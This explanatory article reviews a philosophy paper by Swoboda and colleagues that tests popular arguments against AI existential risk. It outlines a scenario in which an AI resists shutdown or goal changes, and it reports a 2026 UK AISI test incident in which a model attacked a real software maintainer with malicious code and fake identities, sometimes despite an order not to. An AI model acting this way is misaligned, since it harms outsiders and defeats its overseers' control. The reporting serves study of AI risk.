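# Torben Swoboda on popular arguments against AI existential risk

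## Swoboda, the paper and its method

Torben Swoboda is a philosopher at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, who writes about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Swoboda is best known in the AI risk debate for a paper on the public dispute over whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity and whether that possibility deserves the attention it gets. Some prominent researchers answer yes to both. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner, announced in May 2023 that he was leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI unit, called that year for an international body like the one that assesses climate change. Other well-known figures reply that the worry is speculative, and that AI already does damage through bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

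In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give a philosophical analysis of three such arguments from interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts: the Distraction Argument, the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They judge that none gives a compelling reason to neglect existential risk from AI. The title page lists Swoboda at KU Leuven's Institute of Philosophy and at Vlerick Business School in Brussels.

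### An earlier paper on machines and moral values

Swoboda had already written about AI and human values with Lode Lauwaert, another Leuven philosopher. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024), they argue against the neutrality thesis, an old idea in the philosophy of technology. According to this thesis, a tool has no values of its own, and only its use can be good or bad. One of its main defenders is Joseph Pitt, who took the title of a 2014 paper from the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill".

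Swoboda and Lauwaert take the thesis that technology is neutral to mean that an object's design, taken alone, gives no reason to expect its use to agree with any moral value. To refute the claim that all technology is necessarily neutral, they need only one kind of object whose design does give such a reason.

They build the case on Pitt's own account of values, in which holding a value means ranking possible states of the world from better to worse and acting on that ranking. For example, an honest customer who cannot afford a book puts it back even when nobody is watching, because honesty ranks that option above stealing. A bridge does not rank states of the world. The standard example in this literature is the bridges that the planner Robert Moses allegedly designed to discriminate against black people. Even if the story is true, Pitt can answer that the racism was the architect's, since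 the bridge never makes a choice.

An artificial agent is any program that pursues a goal in some environment without a human directing each step. It makes choices by ranking the actions open to it and taking the top one. Swoboda and Lauwaert argue that if a model of morality inside the program shapes that ranking, the program meets Pitt's conditions for having a value. They require the internal model, so a cash machine that displays the correct balance does not count. It acts in line with honesty, but it contains no representation of honesty and simply follows instructions.

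Swoboda and Lauwaert took their evidence from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues built in 2023 from 134 choose-your-own-adventure text games. Pan's team labelled the scenes and actions under 13 headings, such as killing, stealing, manipulation and deception, and ran several agents through the games. Swoboda and Lauwaert used the published scores to compare agents of the same type with and without a moral component, and ran no new experiments.

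One comparison was between two agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions earn a reward. The first pursued only game achievements. The second had an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on everyday moral judgements that scored each available action for immorality. A higher score lowered the action's estimated reward, so the agent chose it less often. The second agent behaved better than the first in ten categories and worse in three: deception, betrayal and trespassing.

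The other comparison used GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. One version was prompted to be altruistic and humble and not to lie, steal or harm. It did marginally worse than the unprompted version on deception and better on everything else. A version that was also told not to care about achievements was the most moral agent of all.

The agents' failure on deception is awkward for Swoboda and Lauwaert, who say that honesty is one of the values such agents can embody. They suggest that the conscience's training data did not clearly mark white lies and omissions as wrong, and that betrayal may sometimes have been the better option in the story. They could not check either guess without the underlying data. The scores do support the modest conclusion that a designer can push an agent's conduct in a predictable moral direction, which is enough to cast doubt on the neutrality thesis. They give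 much weaker support to the claim that these agents "reliably uphold the embedded moral values". The paper is now dated, as it comes from a time when a story with a few options per scene was a reasonable test for an agent.

In their earlier paper, Swoboda and Lauwaert observe that if the neutrality thesis were correct, giving AI human values would be conceptually impossible. They conclude that AI can be given such values. The later paper on existential risk deals with what might follow if people build very powerful systems and get those values wrong.

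### The co-authors and the paper's reception

Seven people wrote the existential risk paper. One of them, Lode Lauwaert, is professor of philosophy of technology at KU Leuven and holds its Ethics and AI Chair, according to *Lode Lauwaert*, an IFOTES speaker profile for a 2026 congress. The second author, Risto Uuk, is a doctoral researcher at the same university. Andrew Rebera and Ann-Katrien Oimann work both in Leuven and at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, Bartlomiej Chomanski works in Poznań, and Carina Prunkl works in Utrecht.

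Uuk has a longer record on the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning models with many different uses, but Swoboda had no part in the two main papers. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) draws on 86 documents selected from 1,781 and sorts the society-wide threats in them into 13 categories, including discrimination, environmental damage and loss of control over AI. Lauwaert and Prunkl are among its co-authors. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts about 27 measures against such threats, and the experts judged a broad range of the measures effective and feasible. Uuk is the only one of the existential risk paper's seven authors who worked on it. Uuk and Lauwaert are also writing a book together, *The AI Endgame*.

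Uuk's other job matters more for a reader of the paper because it is at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk the paper discusses. The institute's staff page, *Risto Uuk*, lists Uuk as Head of European Policy and Research, with a role in shaping the European Union's AI Act. In *Our Position on AI* (2024), the institute opposes any AI that poses "large-scale and extreme risk to humanity". Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed on the institute's behalf world leaders' calls at the United Nations for restraint in the race to superintelligence, and pressed for practical solutions. In October 2025 Uuk (2025) reposted an appeal to ban the development of superintelligence until it can be made safely.

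The authors declare no competing interests and no funding for the work. The title page names Uuk's employer, so the connection isn't concealed, but declaring no competing interests is odd given that employer's campaign. The campaign has no bearing on whether a conclusion follows from its premises, though it could affect judgment calls, such as which version of a critic's argument to present and which evidence to bring against it. Readers have most reason to check those choices.

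The preprint appeared in January 2025. *Ethics and Information Technology* published the peer-reviewed version, *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues 2026), online that November and later assigned it to an issue dated March 2026 (volume 28, article 7). Its abstract is the same as the preprint's, including a misspelling of Hassabis's first name. The premises and objections discussed here are those of the preprint.

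Crossref, a registry that records citations between scholarly works, listed no citations of the article in March 2026. The article had been online for only about four months, and the count excludes any citations of the preprint, so it is weak evidence about the paper's merits.

### Why reconstruct the critics' arguments?

People who worry that AI could cause human extinction can cite scholarly books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and a body of academic articles, but Swoboda and colleagues think critics of this worry mostly speak through the media. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, questioned at a conference in June 2023 whether the worry deserves serious attention. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who became an executive at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserve our full attention. Swoboda and colleagues oddly count him among "scholars". Melanie Mitchell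 of the Santa Fe Institute told the newspaper El País in 2024 that AI systems were very unlikely to escape control and destroy humanity. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly publication that develops the critics' side rigorously, which is a strong claim about a large literature. The exceptions include a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon.

Swoboda and colleagues develop the critics' arguments for them. They gather statements from the media, write down the premises that would lead from those statements to a conclusion, and test whether the resulting argument is valid and sound. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, "No computer program can hurt anyone; this is a computer program; so it cannot hurt anyone" is valid but unsound, because the first premise is false. This method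 is useful because anyone who disagrees with the verdict has to point to a premise, or to the step between premises and conclusion, and explain what is wrong with it.

Swoboda and colleagues do not claim that these three arguments are the only ones in circulation. They offer a "plausible reconstruction" of a line of thought and quote individuals only to illustrate it, without attributing any premise to a named critic.

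This second reservation spares the authors a long dispute about who meant what, but it leaves their refutations open to an objection. When they refute a premise, a critic can answer, "I never said that", and may well be right. In that case they have refuted their reconstruction but not the critic's actual view. The method can prove much only if each argument appears in the strongest form that its sources allow.

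The selection of arguments is also open to question. The authors chose the three they believe to be the most popular, but they give no count of articles and describe no search to support this. Three of the authors had just taken part in the taxonomy of systemic risks, which does document its databases, search terms and screening in detail. The three reconstructions also omit an objection that Mitchell raised in the El País interview alongside the remark about distraction, that a superintelligent system would in all likelihood care about human values. This objection challenges the central idea behind the extinction scenario.

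Swoboda and his co-authors summarise the case for AI existential risk and then test three replies to it. They don't try to prove that AI will endanger humanity, and a reader could agree that all three replies fail and still think the risk is small.

### Extinction, and two ways it might happen

People on both sides of the debate use risk terms loosely. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of Aidan Gomez, a critic who uses "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. Yoshua Bengio, who takes the danger seriously, does much the same with "catastrophic risk" and "extreme risk". Swoboda and colleagues use "existential risk" to mean only the risk of human extinction.

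Many philosophers use a broader definition. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia. The authors set these aside because the public debate is mainly about extinction. That is reasonable for a paper about that debate, but it excludes some awkward middle cases. For example, a government that used AI surveillance to hold power forever would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition but not under the paper's, even though it would grow directly out of what AI can do today.

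The authors then describe two routes to extinction. One is through accidents or deliberate misuse, though all their examples are of misuse. In 2022 researchers showed that an AI system for designing medicines could, with little change, propose thousands of possible chemical warfare agents. Language models could give many more people expert knowledge of dangerous pathogens, just as the equipment for making genetic material is getting cheaper. This route doesn't require an AI that has its own goals or is smarter than people.

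The other route, which gets more attention in the literature, is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what humans want. This route usually presupposes either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as humans do, or superintelligence. The authors follow Bostrom in defining superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. They describe in five steps how misalignment could end in extinction.

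1. People find it hard to specify what they want. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and then could not eat. Whoever sets the goal of an AI system may leave the same kind of gap between the request and the intention.
2. Whatever its final goal, the system is likely to adopt certain intermediate goals as well. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence: almost any final goal gives an AI reason to preserve itself, protect its goals and acquire resources. A program for proving theorems and a program for selling shoes have nothing in common except that neither can finish its task once somebody has switched it off. The thesis requires no malice and no fear of death.
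3. An AI that can improve its own intelligence may enter a loop in which every improvement makes the next one easier. The mathematician Irving John Good described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965. It could carry a system far beyond human ability in a short time.
4. People notice that the system is not doing what they meant, and try to shut it down or change its goal. Either move would stop it from achieving the goal it has, so it resists.
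5. If the system is by then superintelligent, it can foresee and counter what people try, through better planning, greater speed and skill at persuasion. The authors conclude that regaining control would be virtually impossible.

Poor specification and instrumental convergence explain why AI would come into conflict with humans, and superintelligence explains why humans would lose. The intelligence explosion mostly affects the timing, since AI could also pass human ability gradually, giving people longer to notice and respond. Without superintelligence, an uncooperative machine of roughly human ability could still do great harm, but people would have a fair chance of containing it.

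Swoboda and colleagues offer this as a rough line of reasoning and attach no probabilities to it. Much of it is hedged with words like "likely" and "may", and the uncertainty compounds with each step. Suppose, for illustration, that each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it. The chance that all five hold would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. A critic who wanted to bring that figure below 1 per cent by attacking a single step would have to show that the step had less than about a 2.5 per cent chance of holding.

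## The Distraction Argument

According to the Distraction Argument, talk of human extinction draws attention and resources away from the harms AI already causes. Researchers can check much of this claim against budgets, laws and surveys, and some of the best evidence came out after Swoboda and colleagues posted their preprint.

### Who makes the argument

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next month the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors argued that doomsday talk feeds a race between countries to develop AI, which brings companies investment, weakens calls for regulation and makes conflict with AI-powered weapons more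 likely. The editors also objected that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and shut out other views.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, extended the complaint to politicians in a 2024 blog post. He argued that companies can look responsible by worrying aloud about existential risk while doing little about near-term harms, and that political leaders can do the same to cover for their failure to deal with present problems. In an October 2025 interview for the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad said the term "AI safety" should also cover problems such as military uses of AI and the mass theft of information by foreign governments. He argued that people who worry about extinction have captured the term, which makes it harder to get money and attention for other risks.

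Timnit Gebru made a more personal version of the argument at the June 2023 conference, calling the extinction story a diversion by the same people who had put large sums into AI companies. Gebru also questioned the credibility of anyone who switches from praising AI to warning about it. A month earlier, Fortune (2023) had reported Gebru's remarks that talk of a super-powerful tool lets its builders disown responsibility: "It's not me that's the problem. It's the tool."

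Scholars make similar arguments. The University of Washington press release *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper in which academic ethicists criticise technology leaders for monopolising the global discussion with predictions of calamity. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the assumptions behind existential risk from AI. They want researchers to focus less on the worst possible outcome and more on how people and institutions embed AI in society. They argue that any AI future has to develop from those arrangements.

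### The reconstruction

Swoboda and colleagues condense the media sources into two premises and a conclusion.

1. Existential risk discourse has four effects: it increases hype and investment in AI; technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation; AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; and political leaders aim their legislative proposals at AI that may exist one day.
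2. If the discourse has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

*Conclusion:* existential risk discourse distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on its premises. For each effect, the authors ask whether it exists, whether existential risk discourse causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from current harms. The list of effects omits Gebru's point about responsibility. A company that blames its tool for a harm may escape blame even if investment, lobbying and legislation don't change, so a reply to the four effects does not answer her complaint.

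### Investment and the executives

Swoboda and colleagues cite the 2024 AI Index, an annual statistical report, which put funding for generative AI at 25.2 billion dollars, nearly eight times the 2022 level. They see no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT excited investors and the resulting rush alarmed people who worry about risk. They add that a person can warn of catastrophe without presenting AI as all-powerful, as researchers do when they study how language models could help someone make a biological weapon. More investment could also pay for work on current harms.

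ChatGPT convincingly explains most of the investment, though doomsday talk may have contributed a smaller share. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement and still race ahead. A critic may see this as advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. But this is a guess about how investors think, and it needs data. The hope that new investment will also go towards addressing current harms is a guess too.

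Executives are prominent in the policy debate, but academics, politicians, philanthropists and people from civil society also signed the statement. Swoboda and colleagues attribute the executives' prominence to the power and money they already had. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing down risks. Swoboda and colleagues accept that lobbying for self-regulation could distract from current harms, but they see such lobbying as ordinary commercial behaviour. They think warnings about extinction strengthen the case for regulating AI now.

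A list of signatures shows who agreed with a statement, but very little about who gets to meet ministers. The tobacco comparison can also help the critics. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* opens with the same history of American cigarette executives deciding in December 1953 to answer damaging findings by calling for more research. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group, argues that AI executives have adopted a radically different strategy. If companies normally minimise the dangers of their products, there must be some reason why AI companies advertise theirs. The executives may believe what they say. Critics suspect that the executives find a distant catastrophe more comfortable to discuss than a present one. The comparison with tobacco can't show which explanation is right.

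### What companies talk about

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies consistently steer public discussion towards the future. They give two counterexamples. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the image feature offline. That July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning authorities about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues infer that OpenAI was trying to limit discussion of all harms, which differs from shifting the discussion to extinction.

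Neither example is strong evidence against the critics. Google was responding to a public embarrassment and could hardly have stayed silent. The OpenAI example is weak because a company can discourage its staff from reporting specific problems while its leaders speak in general terms about the fate of humanity, which is close to what the critics allege.

Swoboda and his coauthors make a good point about incentives. A company that tells legislators its product might kill everyone risks being regulated sooner, because they may believe it. They also admit that corporate talk about existential risk could cause some distraction if it were very abstract, dealt only with systems that don't exist yet and explicitly played down current harms.

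### What legislators did

Most of the evidence on lawmaking comes from California. In 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. He said the bill could burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation, and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive. Swoboda and colleagues also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. They conclude that politicians were dealing with present problems and critically assessing proposals about future ones.

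But the legislature had to pass the bill before Newsom could veto it, so California's lawmakers had already given catastrophic risk a good deal of their time. The veto also became weaker evidence in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. To show that such legislation is a distraction, a critic would have to name a measure against some present harm that failed because lawmakers were busy with SB 53.

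Governments took up the extinction question in 2023. Price and Connelly (2023) observed in *Nature and the Machines*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, that the question had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that Britain's AI Safety Summit that November emphasised existential risk, but they consider this normal for an international meeting, which has to concentrate on global problems. Climate summits likewise deal with global warming and leave air pollution mostly to national governments.

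Since then the political agenda has shifted towards present harms. According to a 2025 article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, policymakers turned away from existential risk at that year's AI Action Summit in Paris. In the 2026 US midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. If three years of talk about extinction had crowded out present harms, a national election campaign should have been one of the first places to show it. Critics could claim some credit for the campaign's focus, since they had spent those years stressing present harms, and nobody can know what candidates would have campaigned on without them.

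### How much distraction is enough?

Swoboda and colleagues call the claims about distraction "largely unsupported", but they allow that the four effects could lead to "some" distraction, in practice as well as in principle, even if not a significant amount. For example, people who worry about bias may want developers to remove prejudice and abuse from the training data, while people who worry about extinction may think this achieves nothing. A team with limited time would then have to choose which group's priorities to follow.

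The reconstructed argument concludes that the discourse distracts, without the word "significant", so even a small distraction would make the conclusion true. Swoboda and his coauthors can reject it only by reading it as a stronger claim about significant distraction. They should have written that claim as the conclusion, since it is probably what most critics mean.

In another respect, Swoboda and colleagues make the critics' task too hard. The opening premise claims all four effects together, so it is false if any one of them is missing. A critic could claim just one, such as that companies use extinction talk to steer public discussion. The objection that ChatGPT explains the growth in investment would then be irrelevant. Because Swoboda and colleagues examine each effect separately, most of their objections still apply to the narrower argument, but so do their concessions. They accept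 that a company could distract people to some degree if it talked only about imaginary future systems and belittled current harms. That concession gives a critic who relies on corporate framing alone most of what the argument needs.

### Is attention zero-sum?

The linking premise assumes that attention to extinction takes attention away from something else. Häggström, a mathematician who mostly sympathizes with AI safety, sets out the alternatives with a simple model. AI safety, which deals with existential risk, and AI ethics, which deals with current harms, both belong to a larger subject, the consequences of AI for society. If that subject gets a fixed amount of attention, more attention to safety means less for ethics. But more attention to safety may also increase interest in the whole subject, and some of that interest may go to ethics.

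Suppose attention to safety rises by *a*, and this raises attention to the whole subject by *k* times *a*. Attention to ethics then changes by (*k* − 1) times *a*. If *k* is 0, ethics loses as much attention as safety gains. If *k* is 0.8, ethics loses a fifth of what safety gains, which would count as "some" distraction. If *k* is above 1, ethics gains attention too. So it isn't enough for Swoboda and his co-authors to say that attention need not be zero-sum, because ethics loses whenever *k* is below 1.

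As evidence, Swoboda and colleagues cite indicators from 2023, when talk of extinction took off. Online searches for most of the AI ethics researchers and organisations in the data held steady or grew. A statistical model of the searches gave mixed results. A rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 in interest in copyright and a rise of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. Funding held up too. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the League $1.33 million over three years, and that November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms.

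Häggström thinks these indicators point quite clearly to a net gain for AI ethics that year, but warns that they can't establish causes. ChatGPT had made people curious about everything to do with AI, so AI ethics could have grown for that reason and still gained less than it would have without the talk of extinction.

An experiment can deal with that problem because the researcher decides who hears about extinction. In a 2023 experiment that Häggström cites, Friedrich found that people who first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of tackling AI ethics problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a much fuller test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The published version of the Swoboda paper, which came out seven months later, does not cite it.

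Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in all. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Britons and 1,500 Americans in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

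The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms, where a negative number would be a sign of distraction.

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
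| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the 0.18 rise was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The 0.42 fall, the one result that looks like distraction, just missed the usual threshold and did not reappear in the larger June sample. There, participants in every group considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation.

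The ratings are much weaker evidence about budgets and laws, because a participant can give every danger a ten. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money, so they have to choose between dangers. An experiment that asked officials to divide a fixed budget after reading the headlines would test the critics' concern more directly. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage.

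*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk was the worst theme for mobilising people in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. Trippenbach and colleagues want to build public pressure for AI regulation, so they had no obvious motive to find their gravest warning ineffective. Online searches for "AI extinction" also stayed extremely low despite the open letters and summits. A message that so few people respond to can hardly be distracting the public from other issues. It also can't be doing much to amplify public concern about current harms, which Swoboda and colleagues hope it will do. Trippenbach and colleagues add that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. If distraction happens at all,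 it may well happen in ministries and foundations, where public opinion surveys cannot detect it.

A real trade-off is most likely in charitable funding. In the Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad said that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar, had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more towards AI safety and away from causes such as saving lives for about 5,000 dollars each. His figure looks high compared with the estimate by the host, Jacob Haimes, that total spending on AI safety in 2024 was about 180 million dollars. Whatever the amount, the people who lose out in this example are those who need cheap medical help. The reconstructed argument covers only harms from AI, so it leaves out what may be the clearest case of competition for money.

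### If the risk is real

If a health ministry spends a year on a pandemic plan and does less about hospital infections as a result, the plan has distracted it. Whether that is a mistake depends on how likely a pandemic is, how bad it would be and how much the plan would help. In the same way, existential risk discourse could distract people from current harms and still be worthwhile.

Some critics accept that the long-term worries are legitimate. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development in March 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that such concerns were valid in the long term but that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms, as Techdirt reported. Other critics reject the worries, including the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, who has dismissed existential risk as a "ghost story". Häggström replies that if Whittaker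 is right, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere, but if Whittaker is wrong, work on the risk is critical. The disagreement about distraction is then mostly about the size of the risk, which the Distraction Argument does not settle.

The Brookings article takes a more moderate position. It recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent risks, because resources are limited, but says that they must also understand the existential threat. Someone who holds this view can accept all of Swoboda and colleagues' objections to neglecting existential risk and still think that it gets too much attention.

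## The Argument from Human Frailty

Swoboda and colleagues use the name "Argument from Human Frailty" for the view that AI threatens people only because people are careless, gullible or malicious. On this view, societies already have good reasons to work on those failings, and that work would also deal with any risk of extinction. A critic can therefore accept that AI is dangerous and still see little point in studying machine takeovers.

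### What counts as a frailty

Swoboda and colleagues define human frailties as the limits people have because of their typical attributes. Physical frailties include limited speed and stamina. Mental frailties include bias, forgetfulness and limited knowledge, and moral ones include selfishness and recklessness. Organisations and communities also have collective frailties.

Any of these can affect how people design, use or regulate a technology. For example, an engineer might train a hiring program on poor data without checking it, a doctor might trust a diagnostic program too much, and a regulator might listen only to the largest companies.

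The idea comes largely from two sets of expert comments. In May 2023 the Science Media Centre, a London press office that supplies journalists with scientists' views, published reactions to the extinction statement. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype", and the language-processing researcher Maria Liakata feared that AI would amplify the effects of poor human decisions. The following year RAND, an American research organisation, published a discussion among its experts. Benjamin Boudreaux described a slow-moving disaster in which the problems AI already causes get worse. Edward Geist warned that a system could do serious harm by doing what people told it to do when they should have told it something else. This is King Midas's mistake again, and people who fear extinction start from the same problem.

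### The reconstruction

1. Human frailty is a necessary condition of AI posing existential risk.
2. If so, people can reduce existential risk from AI by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore people can reduce existential risk from AI in this way.
4. There are reasons to spend resources on reducing those frailties that have nothing to do with existential risk.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of existential risk based on AGI, superintelligence or AI takeover.

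*Conclusion:* there is little need to devote significant resources to such scenarios.

The argument is valid, but its opening premise covers every AI system anyone might ever build, whereas the experts spoke mainly about current and near-future AI and about which dangers are most pressing.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise, because reducing a risk is different from making it small. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake in a given year. The chance that at least one makes such a mistake is about 18 per cent. If better habits halve each company's chance, the total falls to just under 10 per cent. Work on frailty would then have reduced the risk, as the third statement requires, but a chance of extinction near 10 per cent would still deserve a great deal of attention.

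Swoboda and colleagues ask why anyone should have to choose between research on AI takeover and work on human failings. A critic could reply that money and skilled people are limited, so a researcher who spends a year on takeover scenarios does not spend it on better regulation. Swoboda and colleagues answer in a footnote that the critic would have to substantiate this trade-off. The critic also assumes that takeover research would take resources from work on human failings, when it could take them from the much larger effort to make AI more capable. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni (2026) reported for Reuters that safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in a sample week in July 2026. Anthropic called the figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it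 advanced safety and capability equally.

Another objection to the fifth premise is that people may have to study extreme scenarios to learn which frailties matter. A critic can answer that engineers learned most of what they know about human error from ordinary accidents, and that nobody needs to imagine a superintelligence to see that rushed testing is dangerous. This is a good answer for failings that have already caused trouble, but a weaker one for choices that are harmless with today's systems and become dangerous with more capable ones.

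### Is every disaster somebody's fault?

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that every existential risk from AI requires human frailty. They imagine researchers who work separately and do nothing wrong, but whose results together create a serious danger. For example, one laboratory might enable AI to plan further ahead while another makes it far cheaper to run, and each might check its own work properly.

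A defender can call this a collective frailty, since the laboratories failed to coordinate. Swoboda and colleagues concede that such replies have merit. But they think that if every counterexample is reinterpreted as frailty, the premise means only that any harm from technology goes back to some human decision or limitation. The premise is then trivially true and gives no guidance about what to fix.

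This triviality objection results partly from their own definition. They count limited knowledge as a frailty, so any disaster that a better-informed person would have prevented is by definition due to human frailty. Sharkey's complaint about gullibility was much narrower.

The defender's best response is to replace the broad definition with a list of particular failings, such as rushed testing, weak regulation and deliberate misuse. The premise is then informative, but it may be false. Careful and well-regulated developers could follow every known precaution and still train a system that pursues the wrong goals, because nobody yet knows a reliable way to prevent this.

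The defender could cover that case by adding misalignment to the list of frailties, and Swoboda and colleagues do include "failure to ensure value alignment" among the frailties in design. But reducing frailty would then include working out how to give very capable AI the right goals. Much of the research on takeover scenarios is about this problem, so the defender could hardly call that research unnecessary.

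### A test that reached real people

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, shows how human error and a model's conduct can combine. In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a difficult cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those runs involved Mythos 5, a Claude model that made 43 attempts in all. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

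AISI's staff had made several choices that allowed this to happen. They gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, because they wanted to measure the models' full abilities. They had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. In a number of runs, they had also set up the task wrongly, so that going beyond the intended limits appeared to be the only way to succeed. They had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because earlier experience had not suggested that this was necessary.

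However, nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and in some runs a model overstepped even though it had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case in a simulation that could not affect the outside world. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still continued the attack in every run they observed, even with 16 additions.

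They then added an explicit order not to attack, and Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A clear instruction might therefore have prevented the incident, which supports the human error explanation. But a person who knew that an attack would hurt a stranger would not normally need the instruction. Other models behaved similarly, and six of the seven in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

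The incident required both the model's attack and the staff's choices that allowed it to reach the outside world. A critic can therefore truthfully say that there would have been no incident without human error, but it doesn't follow that correcting human error is the only remedy, or the best one.

It may well be the best for tests. AISI (2026) holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. In ordinary use, though, the model's own conduct matters more, because people want AI agents to send messages and change files on the open internet, and cutting them off would remove much of their value.

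The incident also supports the objection about finding the relevant frailties. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. To notice the mistake in time, someone would have had to think about what a more capable model might do with the same access. Studying superintelligence involves the same kind of thinking, applied to far more capable systems.

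### When AI does the research

In January 2025, Swoboda and colleagues also suggested that a danger could come from research done by AI, alone or with people. That possibility has since become much less hypothetical. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research is done by AI. Soni reported that, by the company's own estimate, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

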